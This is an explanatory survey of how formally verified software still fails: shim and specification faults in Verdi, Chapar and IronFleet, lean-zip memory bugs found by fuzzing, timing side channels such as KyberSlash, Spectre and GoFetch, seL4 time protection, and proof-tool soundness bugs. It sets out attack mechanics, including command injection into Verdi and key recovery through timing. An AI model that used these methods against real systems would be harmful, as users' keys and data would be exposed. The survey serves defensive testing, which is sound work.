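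Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three research prototypes in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). IronFleet and Verdi each keep identical copies of data on several servers, which appear to clients as a single server. Chapar is a key-value store with a weaker guarantee about the order in which clients see changes. The researchers read the code and specifications, ran the systems while disturbing their networks and disks, and checked whether a fault in one system also occurred in the others. They also looked for faults reported in unverified systems.

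They spent more than eight months on this and found 16 faults, none of them in the protocols, even though they searched specifically for mistakes there. The last column shows whether the test kit they built afterwards can detect each fault.

| Place | System | Fault | Consequence | Kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim | Verdi | Expects one network read to return a whole request | Server crashes | Yes |
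| Shim | Verdi | Does not mark separators inside client input | Client can inject commands | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Cannot handle an incomplete entry in the log | Server crashes whenever it tries to recover | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Erases the old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one | A crash in between loses data | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Takes any failure to open the snapshot to mean that none exists | Server silently forgets earlier operations | Yes |
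| Shim | Verdi | Has too small a buffer for incoming packets | Server crashes | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Tries to send more than a packet can hold | Server stops answering clients | Yes |
| Shim | Verdi | Runs out of stack memory | Server crashes | No |
| Shim | Chapar | Accepts duplicated packets | Old values overwrite new ones | Yes |
| Shim | Chapar | Does not resend lost packets | Some clients never see an update | Yes |
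| Shim | Chapar | Leaves part of an oversized message in a buffer | Corrupted data reaches storage | Yes |
| Tool | IronFleet | Build tool overlooks a crash of the prover | Any program passes | Yes |
| Tool | IronFleet | Verifier mishandles an interruption | An interrupted check counts as a success | No |
| Tool | IronFleet | 64-bit prover comes with 32-bit libraries | Prover cannot start | Yes |
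| Specification | IronFleet | Does not require each request to take effect exactly once | A faulty server could pass | Yes |
| Specification | Chapar | Tests the wrong variable in an example client | A real inconsistency could pass | No |

The stack fault is hard to classify as a shim fault. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another ran out of stack memory while using a recursive function to list the missing requests. Coq had generated that function from verified code, but the proof didn't cover stack use. Fonseca and colleagues place the fault in the shim's run-time environment, which is fair in that the function would have returned the right list on a machine with unlimited stack memory. The distinction hardly matters to an operator, because the server that had fallen behind could bring down the others one after another.

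### Injecting a command into Verdi

Verdi's clients send commands as text, with spaces between the parts of a command and a new line between commands. The shim did not mark spaces and new lines that were part of a key, so a client could ask for a "key" that contained an entire second command. Fonseca and colleagues stored value1, value2 and value3 under key1, key2 and key3. They then sent a request for key1 with a request for key2 hidden inside it. The server executed both and sent two answers, but the client expected one answer per request and kept matching them up in order:

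| Client asks for | Client receives | Which is really the answer to |
|---|---|---|
| key1, with the hidden request | value1 | the request for key1 |
| key1 | value2 | the hidden request for key2 |
| key2 | value1 | the previous request for key1 |
| key3 | value2 | the previous request for key2 |

Each later command received the answer to the command before it. The hidden command could also have changed data. If a website used Verdi and let visitors choose a key, such as a user name, a visitor could have issued commands that the website was not designed to send. The verified code could not have prevented this, because the commands looked like two ordinary requests by the time they reached it.

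### A duplicated packet in Chapar

Chapar promises *causal consistency*. If one change led to another, anyone who sees the second must also be able to see the first. Its servers sent each other updates over UDP, a simple way of sending packets that may lose, reorder or duplicate them. Fonseca and colleagues broke the promise like this:

1. Client A stores "NA" under a key, then replaces it with "Request".
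2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under a second key.
3. The network delivers the packet with "NA" to a third server again.
4. Client C, which uses that server, reads "Reply" under the second key but "NA" under the first.

Client C sees the reply but not the request that caused it. Before applying an update, a Chapar server checks that it has already applied every update the new one depends on. An old update passes this check, so the server applied it again and overwrote the newer value. The protocol was designed for a network with reliable packet delivery, which UDP does not guarantee.

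Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires. That is true, but because the proof relies on this assumption, it could be valid even though the store returned stale data. They suggested several repairs. Some would change the shim, for example by not using UDP, and one would change the model to represent messages arriving out of order.

### Exactly once in IronFleet

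IronFleet had no faults in its shim; its problem was in the specification. It had the least unverified code of the three systems, and its developers had proved that its messages always fit into a packet.

A client that gets no answer usually resends its request. If the request was "add 1 to the counter" and only the answer got lost, the server must recognise the repeat and not add 1 again. IronFleet's server recognised repeats, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. They also combined the specification with a simple counter's specification and proved that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

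The developers disagreed that this was a fault. They already knew about the omission and did not regard exactly-once execution as part of *linearizability*, the consistency property they set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make the limit clear. The server itself was correct, so "fault" may be too strong. But a programmer who read "linearizability" and built a payment system on the server could easily have expected exactly-once execution, which the proof did not guarantee. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they also missed the gap at first.

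Chapar's specification fault was a simple mistake in an example client. The client checks for a post that reads "Uploaded" and then fetches the photo that should go with it. It was supposed to report an error if the photo was missing, but it tested whether the post was empty instead. The client had already confirmed that the post read "Uploaded", so this test could never fail.

### Detecting the faults automatically

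Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a test kit called PK. It includes three small programs that connect directly to Verdi's shim, without any of the verified code. Each tests one thing that the verified code relies on: intact messages between servers, intact messages between clients and servers, or an intact log after a crash. PK also contains a *fuzzer*, which disturbs the environment only in ways that a real operating system permits. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes halfway and makes system calls fail.

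Other parts of PK check the proof itself. One disables random pieces of the verified code and looks for versions that still pass verification, which is how it detects the exactly-once gap. Another runs the verifier in situations where it should report failure. IronFleet's build tool failed this test because it stopped reading the verifier's output at the summary line, which reported "0 errors", and missed the later message that the prover had crashed. The mismatched libraries in the package made the prover crash every time, so even a program that asserted a falsehood passed.

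PK finds 13 of the 16 faults, but its developers designed it after finding those faults and with them in mind, so this figure doesn't show what share of unknown faults it would catch. The location of the faults is a more useful result. They clustered in a few hundred lines of specification, shim and auxiliary tools, out of tens of thousands of lines in each system, and a few hundred lines take little effort to test thoroughly.

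### lean-zip

The same pattern appeared in a program that AI agents wrote. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. They also proved theorems about it. One of the main ones is this:

> decompress(compress(data)) = data, for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes

The theorem rules out losing or changing data when a file is compressed and then decompressed. But two functions that only copy their input would also satisfy it. The theorem covers only files that lean-zip compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

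Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip in April 2026 and published the results on the blog kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan first removed all the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI system doing the testing, could not tell that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, feeding lean-zip some 106 million inputs while other tools checked for memory errors. Claude also wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

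Four inputs crashed the program, and Claude found two faults. The first was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and stop.

The second was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses to manage memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. Computers calculate such sizes with 64 bits, and results wrap around at 2⁶⁴. If n is the largest possible number, the calculation is:

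> (2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps around to 23

The runtime therefore reserved about 23 bytes but let the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. A tiny ZIP file with a suitably chosen false size could trigger this. The fault affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point, and the developers soon fixed it. Both faults began with the same unchecked number in the archive reader. Comparing that number with the real file size would have prevented both in lean-zip, though other Lean programs would still have had the faulty runtime.

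Some readers on Hacker News objected to the post's title because no proved statement had turned out to be false. One compared it to writing that a test suite had shown a program to be free of bugs, then reporting a bug in a file that the tests never touched. Several pointed out that the runtime is separate from Lean's proof kernel. A fault in the kernel would have been more serious because it could have made the proofs worthless, as with the soundness bug that Lean (2026) fixed in July.

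Gopinathan answered that the whole program is a fair target, because someone who loses their bitcoins to a buffer overflow won't care that it was in the runtime, especially if they had been told the software was free of bugs. Another commenter observed that programmers tend to think of "the program" as the code they wrote, while users think of it as what they run.

The critics are right that both faults were outside the proofs, and Gopinathan acknowledges this in the post. But Gopinathan's view is more useful to users, because their decisions depend on the program they run.

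### How much the proofs helped

These results suggest that proof works where people apply it. The strongest evidence is that Csmith found no middle-end faults in CompCert. The distributed systems also support this conclusion. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol faults in the verified systems in eight months, while a year of fault reports for four mature unverified systems included 12, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have far more features and users than a research prototype. Still, finding no protocol faults is a good result for software that is so hard to program.

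lean-zip is weaker evidence. Gopinathan reports no memory errors in its own code, but Lean's design prevents most such errors in any Lean program, with or without theorems. Claude's assessment of the code, written without knowing that it was verified, also gave the credit to the language. To test what the proofs added, one would have to fuzz a similar Lean library without proofs and look for wrong output as well as crashes.

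Fault reports for the unverified systems suggest that proofs protect the parts that cause few of the problems. Of 555 reports, 12 (about 2 percent) concerned the protocol, while 230 concerned storage on individual machines and 160 concerned management tools, together about 70 percent. Even a perfect proof of the protocol would have prevented only a small share of the problems users reported, though a protocol fault can corrupt data on every server at once and is very hard to track down.

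The two conclusions are compatible, and which matters more depends on the program. In a compiler, the optimising passes are large and intricate, and they produce many of the dangerous faults, so proving them correct removes a lot of risk. In a data store, the protocol is a small part of a big system, so proving it correct removes less. A buyer can judge the value of a proof by looking at what share of past faults in similar software occurred in the kind of code it covers. The libcrux library is closer to the data store than to the compiler, because most of its reported faults were in unverified code around the algorithms.

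### Listing the interfaces and testing them

Testing starts with a list of every place where verified code depends on something else. Some authors now publish one. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the formal specification, the programs that call the verified code, the two processor families the verification covers, and the platform the code runs on. It also makes clear that the proofs don't cover leaks. If no list exists, a tester can build one from the proof's axioms, the functions the verified code calls but does not define, the script that runs the verifier, and every line that reads data from outside.

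The next step is to turn each dependence into an expectation that a test could show to be false, and then to try to break it. The faults in this section suggest these tests, among others:

| Expectation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| One read returns one whole request | Deliver requests in pieces, split at every possible point |
| Each update arrives exactly once | Drop, repeat and reorder packets |
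| A disk write either finishes or changes nothing | Stop the server during and between writes |
| A file that won't open doesn't exist | Make the operating system report other errors |
| Client input contains no separators | Put spaces, new lines and whole commands into every field |
| The size stated in a file is true | Try zero, the real size plus one, and the largest possible number |
| Memory for recursion never runs out | Let one server fall very far behind |
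| Printed instructions match the model | Run every instruction with every combination of registers that matters |

Most of these tests can run on the shim alone, as PK's do for Verdi. That makes them faster, and a failure points directly to the code at fault. The recursion test, which has no equivalent in PK, is an exception because it needs the verified code and a lot of data.

When an expectation fails, the developers can change the shim to make the expectation hold, for example by resending lost packets, or they can drop the expectation from the machine model and prove the theorem again without it. The second option takes more work, but then no one has to keep testing whether the expectation holds.

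The tester should also check that the verification run can fail. The simplest test is to add a false statement to the code and see whether the build stops. A more thorough test is to make many small changes to the verified code and see how many the checks catch. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), 492 of 500 altered versions compiled, and the checks caught 396 of them. None of the 96 they missed pointed to a fault in how the verifier generates the conditions it has to prove. But such changes don't directly test how the verifier translates the source code, so the paper still lists that translation as something that has to be trusted.

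A list of dependences can only include those that someone has thought of. A list for lean-zip would probably have covered Lean's runtime in one line, "the runtime is correct", and few testers would have tried a read of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. Fuzzing the complete program with files or messages that an outsider could send found the problem without a list. It makes sense to test the listed dependences and fuzz the complete program, and to repeat both after every change of compiler, operating system or outside service.

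## Checking for leaks through timing and hardware

A program can pass all of those tests and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. Proving that it doesn't requires a machine model that includes what an observer can see.

### A password check that leaks

Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret password of n bytes:

```
for i = 0 to n-1:
    if guess[i] != secret[i]: return false
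return true
```

The loop stops at the first wrong byte, so a guess whose first byte is right takes slightly longer to fail. An attacker who can measure this tries all 256 values for the first byte, keeps the slowest, and moves on to the second. Finding an n-byte password this way takes at most 256 × n guesses, but may take 256ⁿ without timing information. For an eight-byte password, those limits are 2,048 and about 18 billion billion.

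*KyberSlash* (Bernstein, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an early timing attack on passwords in TENEX, an operating system from the 1970s. It credits a 1996 paper by Paul Kocher with making cryptographers aware of the problem.

A *leakage model* describes what an observer can see while a program runs. The usual model doesn't contain a clock. It records which way each branch goes and which memory addresses the program uses, because these decide which instructions run and whether their data is already in a cache. The theorem then compares two runs that differ only in their secrets:

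> For every public input p and all secrets s and s′, Leak(P, p, s) = Leak(P, p, s′).

Programmers call code with this property *constant-time*, although it may well take longer for some public inputs than for others.

The password check fails the test. With the guess "mask" and the secret "moon", the loop continues once and then stops. With the secret "tree", it stops immediately. This version passes:

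```
d = 0
for i = 0 to n-1:
    d = d | (guess[i] ^ secret[i])
return d == 0
```

The operation `^` gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and `|` keeps any nonzero bit that has appeared so far. The loop always runs n times and reads the same addresses in the same order. The proof is by induction. If two runs have the same i, they also have the same next addresses and next branch, and d never influences either. The caller branches on the answer, so a proof about the whole login has to declare the answer public.

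A functional-correctness proof can't distinguish two versions of a program that return the same result for every input, even if one leaks secrets through its timing. To address this, HACL* gives secret numbers a type whose values the program can add and combine but can't branch on or use as addresses. The verifier rejects code that breaks this rule.

### Compilers that put the branches back

The proof may be about source code, while the observer watches the compiled program. ML-KEM decompresses each bit of a secret message to 0 or 1665, and its C reference code avoids a branch by making a mask:

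```
mask = -bit;        // all zeros or all ones
r = mask & 1665;
```

In 2024 PQShield, a company that sells post-quantum cryptography, reported that this step could still leak. With some settings, the Clang compiler replaced the mask with a test of the secret bit and a jump. The rules of C allow this because the result r is the same. PQShield's demonstration recovers an ML-KEM-512 key in less than ten minutes on a laptop by measuring only how long complete *decapsulations* take, in which the receiver uses its secret key to recover the shared one. PQShield has an interest in publicising such problems, but it acknowledges that many combinations of compiler, settings and processor are safe.

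A constant-time proof about the C source would remain true here, but it would not protect anyone running the affected program. HACL* is exposed to this problem when users compile its C code with an ordinary compiler. The libjade library is much less exposed because it is written in Jasmin, a language close to assembly, and the Jasmin team has proved that its compiler preserves the constant-time property.

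### KyberSlash

Some instructions take longer for some numbers than for others, even when the branches and addresses stay the same. Division is the standard example. ML-KEM, which began as an algorithm called Kyber, used it to compress a number t to a single message bit:

> bit = ⌊(2t + 1664) / 3329⌋ mod 2

The quotient is 0 for t = 0, 1 for t = 1665, and 2 for t = 3000, which gives the bits 0, 1 and 0. The number t depends on the secret key.

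Writing a division here was understandable, because compilers usually replace division by a fixed number with multiplication, which is faster and, on most processors, takes the same time for all inputs. Anyone who inspected the compiled code would probably have seen a multiplication. But the GCC compiler generally keeps the division when developers optimise for program size, as they often do for small devices. On 32-bit MIPS processors, a 2024 version of GCC kept it even when optimising for speed.

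Timing differences can be tiny. *SILENT* (2025), a paper on the statistics of timing tests, measured a difference of 20 processor cycles on a Raspberry Pi 2B between inputs chosen to give a slow division and inputs chosen to give a fast one.

Bernstein and colleagues turned such differences into two attacks. KyberSlash1 uses the division above. The attacker sends specially constructed ciphertexts that make t depend on a chosen part of the key, and times each decapsulation. KyberSlash2 uses a division in encryption. The ciphertext is public, but a Kyber receiver checks each message by encrypting it again and comparing the result with the ciphertext it received. The time of this second encryption can show whether the message decrypted to what the attacker guessed. With enough of these timings, the attacker can recover the key.

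| Attack | Processor | Decapsulations | Keys recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KyberSlash1 on Kyber512 | Arm Cortex-A7 | 1,835,008 | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 on Kyber768 | Arm Cortex-M4 | 24,576 | 10 of 10 |
| KyberSlash2 on Kyber768 | Arm Cortex-A55 | 36,864,000 | 1 of 1 |

The attacks on the Cortex-A7 took two to four hours each, and those on the Cortex-M4 less than four minutes. The Cortex-M4 attack also worked when a separate device did the timing, so in some cases the attacker doesn't need to run code on the victim's machine.

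The project's website, KyberSlash (2024), keeps a list of libraries and warns that the list may contain errors. The official reference code, PQClean, liboqs and AWS-LC all had the divisions. Amazon has verified other algorithms in AWS-LC, but those proofs didn't cover its Kyber code. Symbolic Software, the firm that later criticised libcrux, also had to patch its own Kyber library. Libraries that reportedly never had the divisions include libjade, Google's BoringSSL, and LibMLKEM, which has machine-checked proofs and appeared after the announcement.

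Formal methods also helped find the problem, which Bernstein's coauthors at Cryspen first noticed while writing a formally verified implementation of Kyber in Rust. If the type for secret numbers has no division operation, the mistake of dividing a secret is impossible to overlook, whereas the same code passes under a model that covers only branches and memory addresses.

### Speculation, prefetching and clock speed

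Adding division to the model is easy, because the division is there in the program for anyone to see. Spectre was a harder case. Consider a program that checks a position before using it:

```
if (x < length)
    y = table[64 * array[x]];
```

A processor that has to wait for `length` predicts the outcome of the check and continues executing. If the prediction is wrong, it may read a secret beyond the end of `array` and load the entry of `table` that corresponds to the secret. The processor then discards the results, but the table entry stays in the cache. An attacker can time reads of the table to learn which entry was loaded, and therefore the secret. The first published demonstration read about 10,000 bytes a second.

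In the usual leakage model, the program never reads beyond the end of the array, so the model records no leak. A proof of constant time therefore remains valid in that model even though the hardware leaks. Almost every fast processor of the time had this problem, and it affected verified libraries too. Researchers responded with *speculative constant time*, which also accounts for the branches and addresses on paths that a processor might take by mistake. Jasmin can now check code for a version of this property that covers mispredicted branches, and libjade includes protected code for ML-KEM.

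GoFetch, an attack that Boru Chen and colleagues published in 2024, works even against code that has no suspicious branch on any path. Many processors have a *prefetcher*, which loads data into the cache before the program requests it. The one in Apple's M-series chips also inspects the contents of memory. If a value looks like an address, the prefetcher loads the data at that address, even if the program only uses the value as a number. The attacker chooses inputs that make some intermediate result look like an address only if a guess about the key is right, then checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher loaded the data.

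Chen and colleagues extracted a 2048-bit RSA key from Go's standard library in under an hour, and a key from OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman code in just over two hours. They also broke reference implementations of Kyber and of Dilithium, the algorithm that became ML-DSA. The programmers had written all four to be constant-time. None had a machine-checked proof that it was constant-time, but a proof in the usual model would not have covered this attack.

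Hertzbleed is a timing attack that doesn't need a cache. Processors use slightly different amounts of power for different data, and many lower their clock speed when they approach a power limit. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a channel from power to timing. Two runs can therefore execute the same instructions on the same addresses and still take different times. Yingchen Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 by recovering keys for SIKE, an encryption algorithm, over a network. The attack took 36 hours with Cloudflare's library and 89 with Microsoft's. SIKE was unusually vulnerable because some inputs made it calculate with zeros for most of a run, and mathematicians broke the algorithm entirely a few weeks later.

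### How seL4 can keep programs apart in time

A kernel can instead try to stop one program from observing another's use of the hardware. The published confidentiality theorem for seL4 does not cover timing. The project proposes to address this with *time protection*, which Qian Ge and colleagues built into an experimental version of the kernel in 2019.

A covert timing channel through the cache needs two programs that share a processor. One, the Trojan, has a secret and sends it to the other, the spy. The spy fills the cache with its own data, waits for the Trojan to run, and then times how long it takes to read the data again. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the Trojan used, so the Trojan can send a message through which data it reads. Spectre makes the threat more realistic because it lets attackers assemble a Trojan from pieces of innocent code, as *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural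 Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out.

Time protection has three parts:

1. **Partition the large caches.** The address of a piece of memory determines where it can go in the cache. The kernel gives each domain memory whose cache locations don't overlap with any other domain's, and each domain also gets its own copy of the kernel's code.
2. **Flush what is inside the core.** The smallest caches and the stores of past branches are too small to divide, so the kernel resets them whenever it switches domains.
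3. **Pad the switch.** A flush takes longer if the Trojan has changed more data, which would itself be a signal. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time before it starts the next domain. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system designer sets the waiting time for each domain, and it has to be at least as long as the slowest possible flush.

Ge and colleagues estimated how many bits the spy could learn from each signal. These are some of their results on an Intel Haswell processor:

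| Shared hardware | Bits without protection | Bits with time protection |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data cache | 4.0 | 0.0006 |
| Smallest instruction cache | 0.3 | 0.0008 |
| Store of past jump destinations | 1.5 | 0.0004 |
| Second-level cache | 2.7 | 0.05 |

The first three results with protection are small enough to be noise, but the last is a real leak. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced it to 0.006 bits, so the prefetcher was apparently carrying information from one domain to the next. The researchers suspected that the instruction prefetcher caused the rest, but Intel provides no way to turn it off.

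They also showed why each domain needs its own kernel. When two domains shared one, the Trojan could signal through its choice of system calls at 395 bits a second, enough to send a 128-bit key in a third of a second. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel closed that channel. With ten-millisecond time slices, time protection added about 0.3 percent to running time, compared with 3 to 4 percent for flushing every cache.

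### Hardware that can't forget

The problem extends beyond the prefetcher. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* reports that the Intel and Arm processors in Ge's research had no instruction to flush many of the stores inside the core, and some of those stores couldn't be turned off either. Intel's processors could not flush the smallest cache without flushing all the others. None of the processors had an instruction to wait until a fixed time, although waiting in software worked well enough in the measurements.

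A kernel can try to reset a cache by reading a lot of its own data into it. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) found that this was highly ineffective and made switching between programs about fifty times slower. The same project added an instruction to an open RISC-V processor called `fence.t`, which resets all the hidden state in the core and then waits until a set time. Buckley and colleagues report that the instruction requires 0.4 percent more silicon and adds no delay beyond that of flushing the data cache.

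RISC-V is a family of processors whose instruction set anyone may implement, so academics could make the change themselves. Sison also describes a large cache for a newer RISC-V platform. The kernel can divide this cache into partitions of different sizes and flush them one at a time. Someone who runs seL4 on an ordinary Intel or Arm computer has neither feature.

### The state of the proof in 2026

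The earlier confidentiality proof removed every visible choice from seL4's specification, but this approach won't work for timing. The time of a memory access depends on what came before it, and processors reorder accesses in ways that manufacturers don't document, so nobody can write down the exact sequence.

Buckley and colleagues avoid the need for it. They track the set of all addresses the kernel might touch while it serves a domain. If this set stays inside the domain's own partition, they can prove that another domain learns nothing from any sequence of reads, writes and flushes on those addresses. The set can include addresses the kernel never touches, as long as they are also in the partition. The argument should also hold after refinement, because an implementation that touches fewer of these addresses still stays within the set.

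This work has already exposed a weakness in the 2019 version. All domains have to share some of the kernel's data, and that version tried to hide traces of its use by loading it into the cache at every switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't put the cache into a known state, because the result depends on the manufacturer's rules for choosing what to remove. They now think the kernel can avoid the problem by using the shared data only in a fixed, public order.

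Their theorem applies only to a kernel that provably stays within its partitions, on hardware that meets a written list of requirements. Nobody has yet proved that seL4 stays within its partitions. The original plan made every memory read change the model's state, which broke many existing proofs. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, counted more than 685 remaining breakages. The team has switched to a fixed set of addresses for each domain, and aims to prove that no kernel object refers to anything outside it. In June 2026 the proof for the abstract specification was in progress, and the extension to the C code was still to come.

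Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, tried that extension on a few simple kernel functions. Liang showed that if a function in the kernel's intermediate Haskell version stays within the partition, the matching C function does too. The first function took about five weeks of part-time work and the second about one, which is encouraging, though much of the difference came from Liang learning the tools. The result for one function relies on an unproved assumption about a complicated routine it calls. Liang describes covering the whole kernel as "a far-away goal".

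Even when finished, the theorem would also be limited, because it assumes one processor core that runs one thread at a time, and domains that never communicate. If domain A may send messages to B but B may not send messages to A, the time A takes to send a message can depend on what B has been doing, which leaks information from B to A. Sison reports that preventing this requires hardware that can flush a chosen part of the large cache.

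Programs still need constant-time code when the kernel provides time protection. If a server's own calculation takes longer for some keys, a client can detect this from the response time, whatever the kernel does about caches. KyberSlash would therefore work against a vulnerable program even on a version of seL4 with perfect time protection.

### Checking the program that runs

One way to catch leaks that compilers introduce is to examine the compiled code. Bernstein and colleagues adapted Valgrind, a tool that warns when a program relies on memory it never initialised. They mark the secrets as uninitialised, so any branch or address that depends on them triggers a warning. Adam Langley devised this technique years earlier, and their version extends it to instructions such as division. They ran it on more than 1,000 cryptographic implementations and found several possible leaks besides the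 ones in Kyber. The tool checks only the paths that a test run takes, but this matters less for cryptographic code, which usually has few paths. Each result also holds for only one compiler with one set of options.

Binsec/Rel, a tool by Lesly-Ann Daniel, Sébastien Bardin and Tamara Rezk, analyses pairs of runs of a compiled program, but only up to a limit on their length, whereas a proof about the machine code would cover every input. It found leaks that GCC and Clang had added to code that another tool had accepted before the last stages of compilation. Other researchers have modified CompCert and proved that the new version keeps constant-time programs constant-time. That removes the need to check each program separately, but the proof covers only the leaks that the leakage model includes.

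### Asking the hardware for a promise

A *leakage contract* is a statement of what a processor may reveal about the programs it runs. It turns the leakage model from a guess by the software's authors into a claim about the chip, and it divides the proof into two parts:

The software condition is that runs that differ only in secrets give the same contract observations. The hardware condition is that runs with the same contract observations look the same to an attacker.

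A contract specifies what a processor may leak. If the processor leaks nothing more, and the software keeps secrets out of what may leak, then the attacker learns nothing about the secrets. A contract might allow a processor to reveal addresses on mispredicted paths, so the software must keep secrets out of those addresses. A stricter contract forbids that leak, so the chip's designers must prevent it. Marco Guarnieri and colleagues defined a range of such contracts in 2021, and later work proved that small open-source RISC-V processors satisfy some of them.

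Vendors of commercial processors make weaker promises. Arm has a setting under which each instruction on a published list takes the same time whatever data it handles. On Apple's M3, this setting also turns off the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits, but on the M1 and M2 it doesn't. Outsiders can test such promises but can't prove that they hold, because the designs are secret.

Sison wants a coarser contract for seL4. It requires that the kernel can either partition or reset all hardware state that affects timing, and can wait until a fixed time. Buckley and colleagues state the details in formal logic, for example that the time needed to flush a core depends only on what is inside that core.

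### Will the models ever be complete?

Kocher's 1996 paper already listed branches, cache hits, and instructions such as multiplication and division as causes of timing variation, and it warned about compiler optimisations. KyberSlash and the branch that Clang added were therefore known types of problem that the usual checks had left out. Better tools can deal with them, and the model may be close to complete for simple processors that run one instruction after another.

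Fast processors, however, can access memory addresses that the program itself does not. Spectre and GoFetch both exploited such accesses through the cache, which was already a known source of leaks. The accesses came from features that make ordinary programs faster, and manufacturers will keep adding such features. A list of known leaks can't include leaks from future features that manufacturers don't document.

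A coarse contract has a better chance of lasting. Buckley and colleagues argue that if the hardware resets everything at a switch, the proof needs no details about a new predictor or prefetcher, because it already allows for any change the feature could make to the state that gets reset. The manufacturer still has to show that the reset includes the new feature, so each new processor has to be checked, but by one hardware design team instead of by everyone who writes verified software. This seems the most promising route, though it depends on manufacturers, who have so far had little commercial reason to take it. Buckley and colleagues also exclude attackers who use a probe next to the machine to measure its power use or radio emissions.

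Until such contracts exist, the answer depends on who can observe the program. If strangers can run code on the same machine, as on a rented cloud server, all of these attacks matter, and a constant-time proof that omits speculation and prefetching covers only some of them. If attackers can only send messages over a network, most cache attacks are far harder. The user should then ask whether the proof or test covers the compiled program, including division, and whether the clock speed can change with the data.

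## Checking the proof tools

All the proofs described so far are reliable only if the proof tools were right to accept them. Reading the proofs cannot replace reliable tools, because proofs about programs are much longer than the programs. CompCert's 42,000 lines of Coq include about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of correctness proof (Donaldson, 2026).

If a proof tool accepts even one false theorem, such as 0 = 1, someone can use it to "prove" that any program meets any specification, because anything follows from a contradiction.

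### Kernels and solvers

A proof assistant limits this danger with a small proof kernel. *50 years of proof assistants* traces this idea to Edinburgh LCF, a system from the 1970s. In an LCF-style proof assistant, only the kernel can create a theorem, so a mistake in the search code can make the search miss a proof but can't produce a false theorem. Isabelle, which the seL4 team used, works this way. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) also have kernels, which check a complete proof after other code has constructed it.

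Dafny, F* and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, rely on an automatic solver instead. Suppose a routine doubles a positive number x, and its specification requires a result greater than x. The verifier turns this into a question about a possible failure:

> Is there an x with x > 0 and 2x ≤ x?

The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such x exists, and the verifier accepts the routine. If such an x existed, the solver could return it and anyone could check it by hand. An "unsatisfiable" result normally comes with nothing to check, so the user has to trust the solver and the tool that translates the program into a question, both of which are large programs that change often. According to *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, z3, the solver that Verus uses, has had dozens of soundness bugs. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes one in another solver, where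 a misplaced overflow check could have invalidated proofs about zero-knowledge programs, which prove a claim without revealing the data behind it.

Solvers save a lot of work, but they are brittle. Donaldson explains that renaming a variable or reordering some assertions can break a proof that previously succeeded. Engineers on a verified authorisation system at Amazon reported that this delayed deployments. When a correct proof fails, soundness isn't affected, but developers have a reason to turn the check off. The build must therefore be trusted too. For example, Cryspen's build files for libcrux admitted slow modules by default, accepting them without proof.

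### The faults found in 2026

In March 2026, experts guiding Claude Opus 4.6 found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. That is a lot, since Monniaux and Boulmé had counted about one critical bug a year in Rocq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel but some in unofficial kernels.

In July, Patrick Hulin, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, which was fixed in version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026). The kernel has to reject definitions that contain leftover variables with no meaning outside the proof that introduced them. It did this for ordinary definitions and theorems, but not for *opaque* declarations, whose contents are hidden from later proofs.

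Three days after that fix, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that repeating one step eventually turns every positive whole number into 1. The step is to halve the number if it is even, and otherwise to triple it and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried for almost a century to settle the question.

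Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, as did nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The disproof added no axioms and used no *escape hatch*, a language feature that makes a verifier accept a claim without proof. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip in April, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a falsehood and reported a kernel bug, number 14576. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour later.

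Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained the bug in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean users can define a data type by listing the ways to build its values. When one type is nested in another, as when a tree contains a list of smaller trees, the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the nesting. The auxiliary type omitted some parameters because none of its fields mentioned them, and the kernel never checked those parameters.

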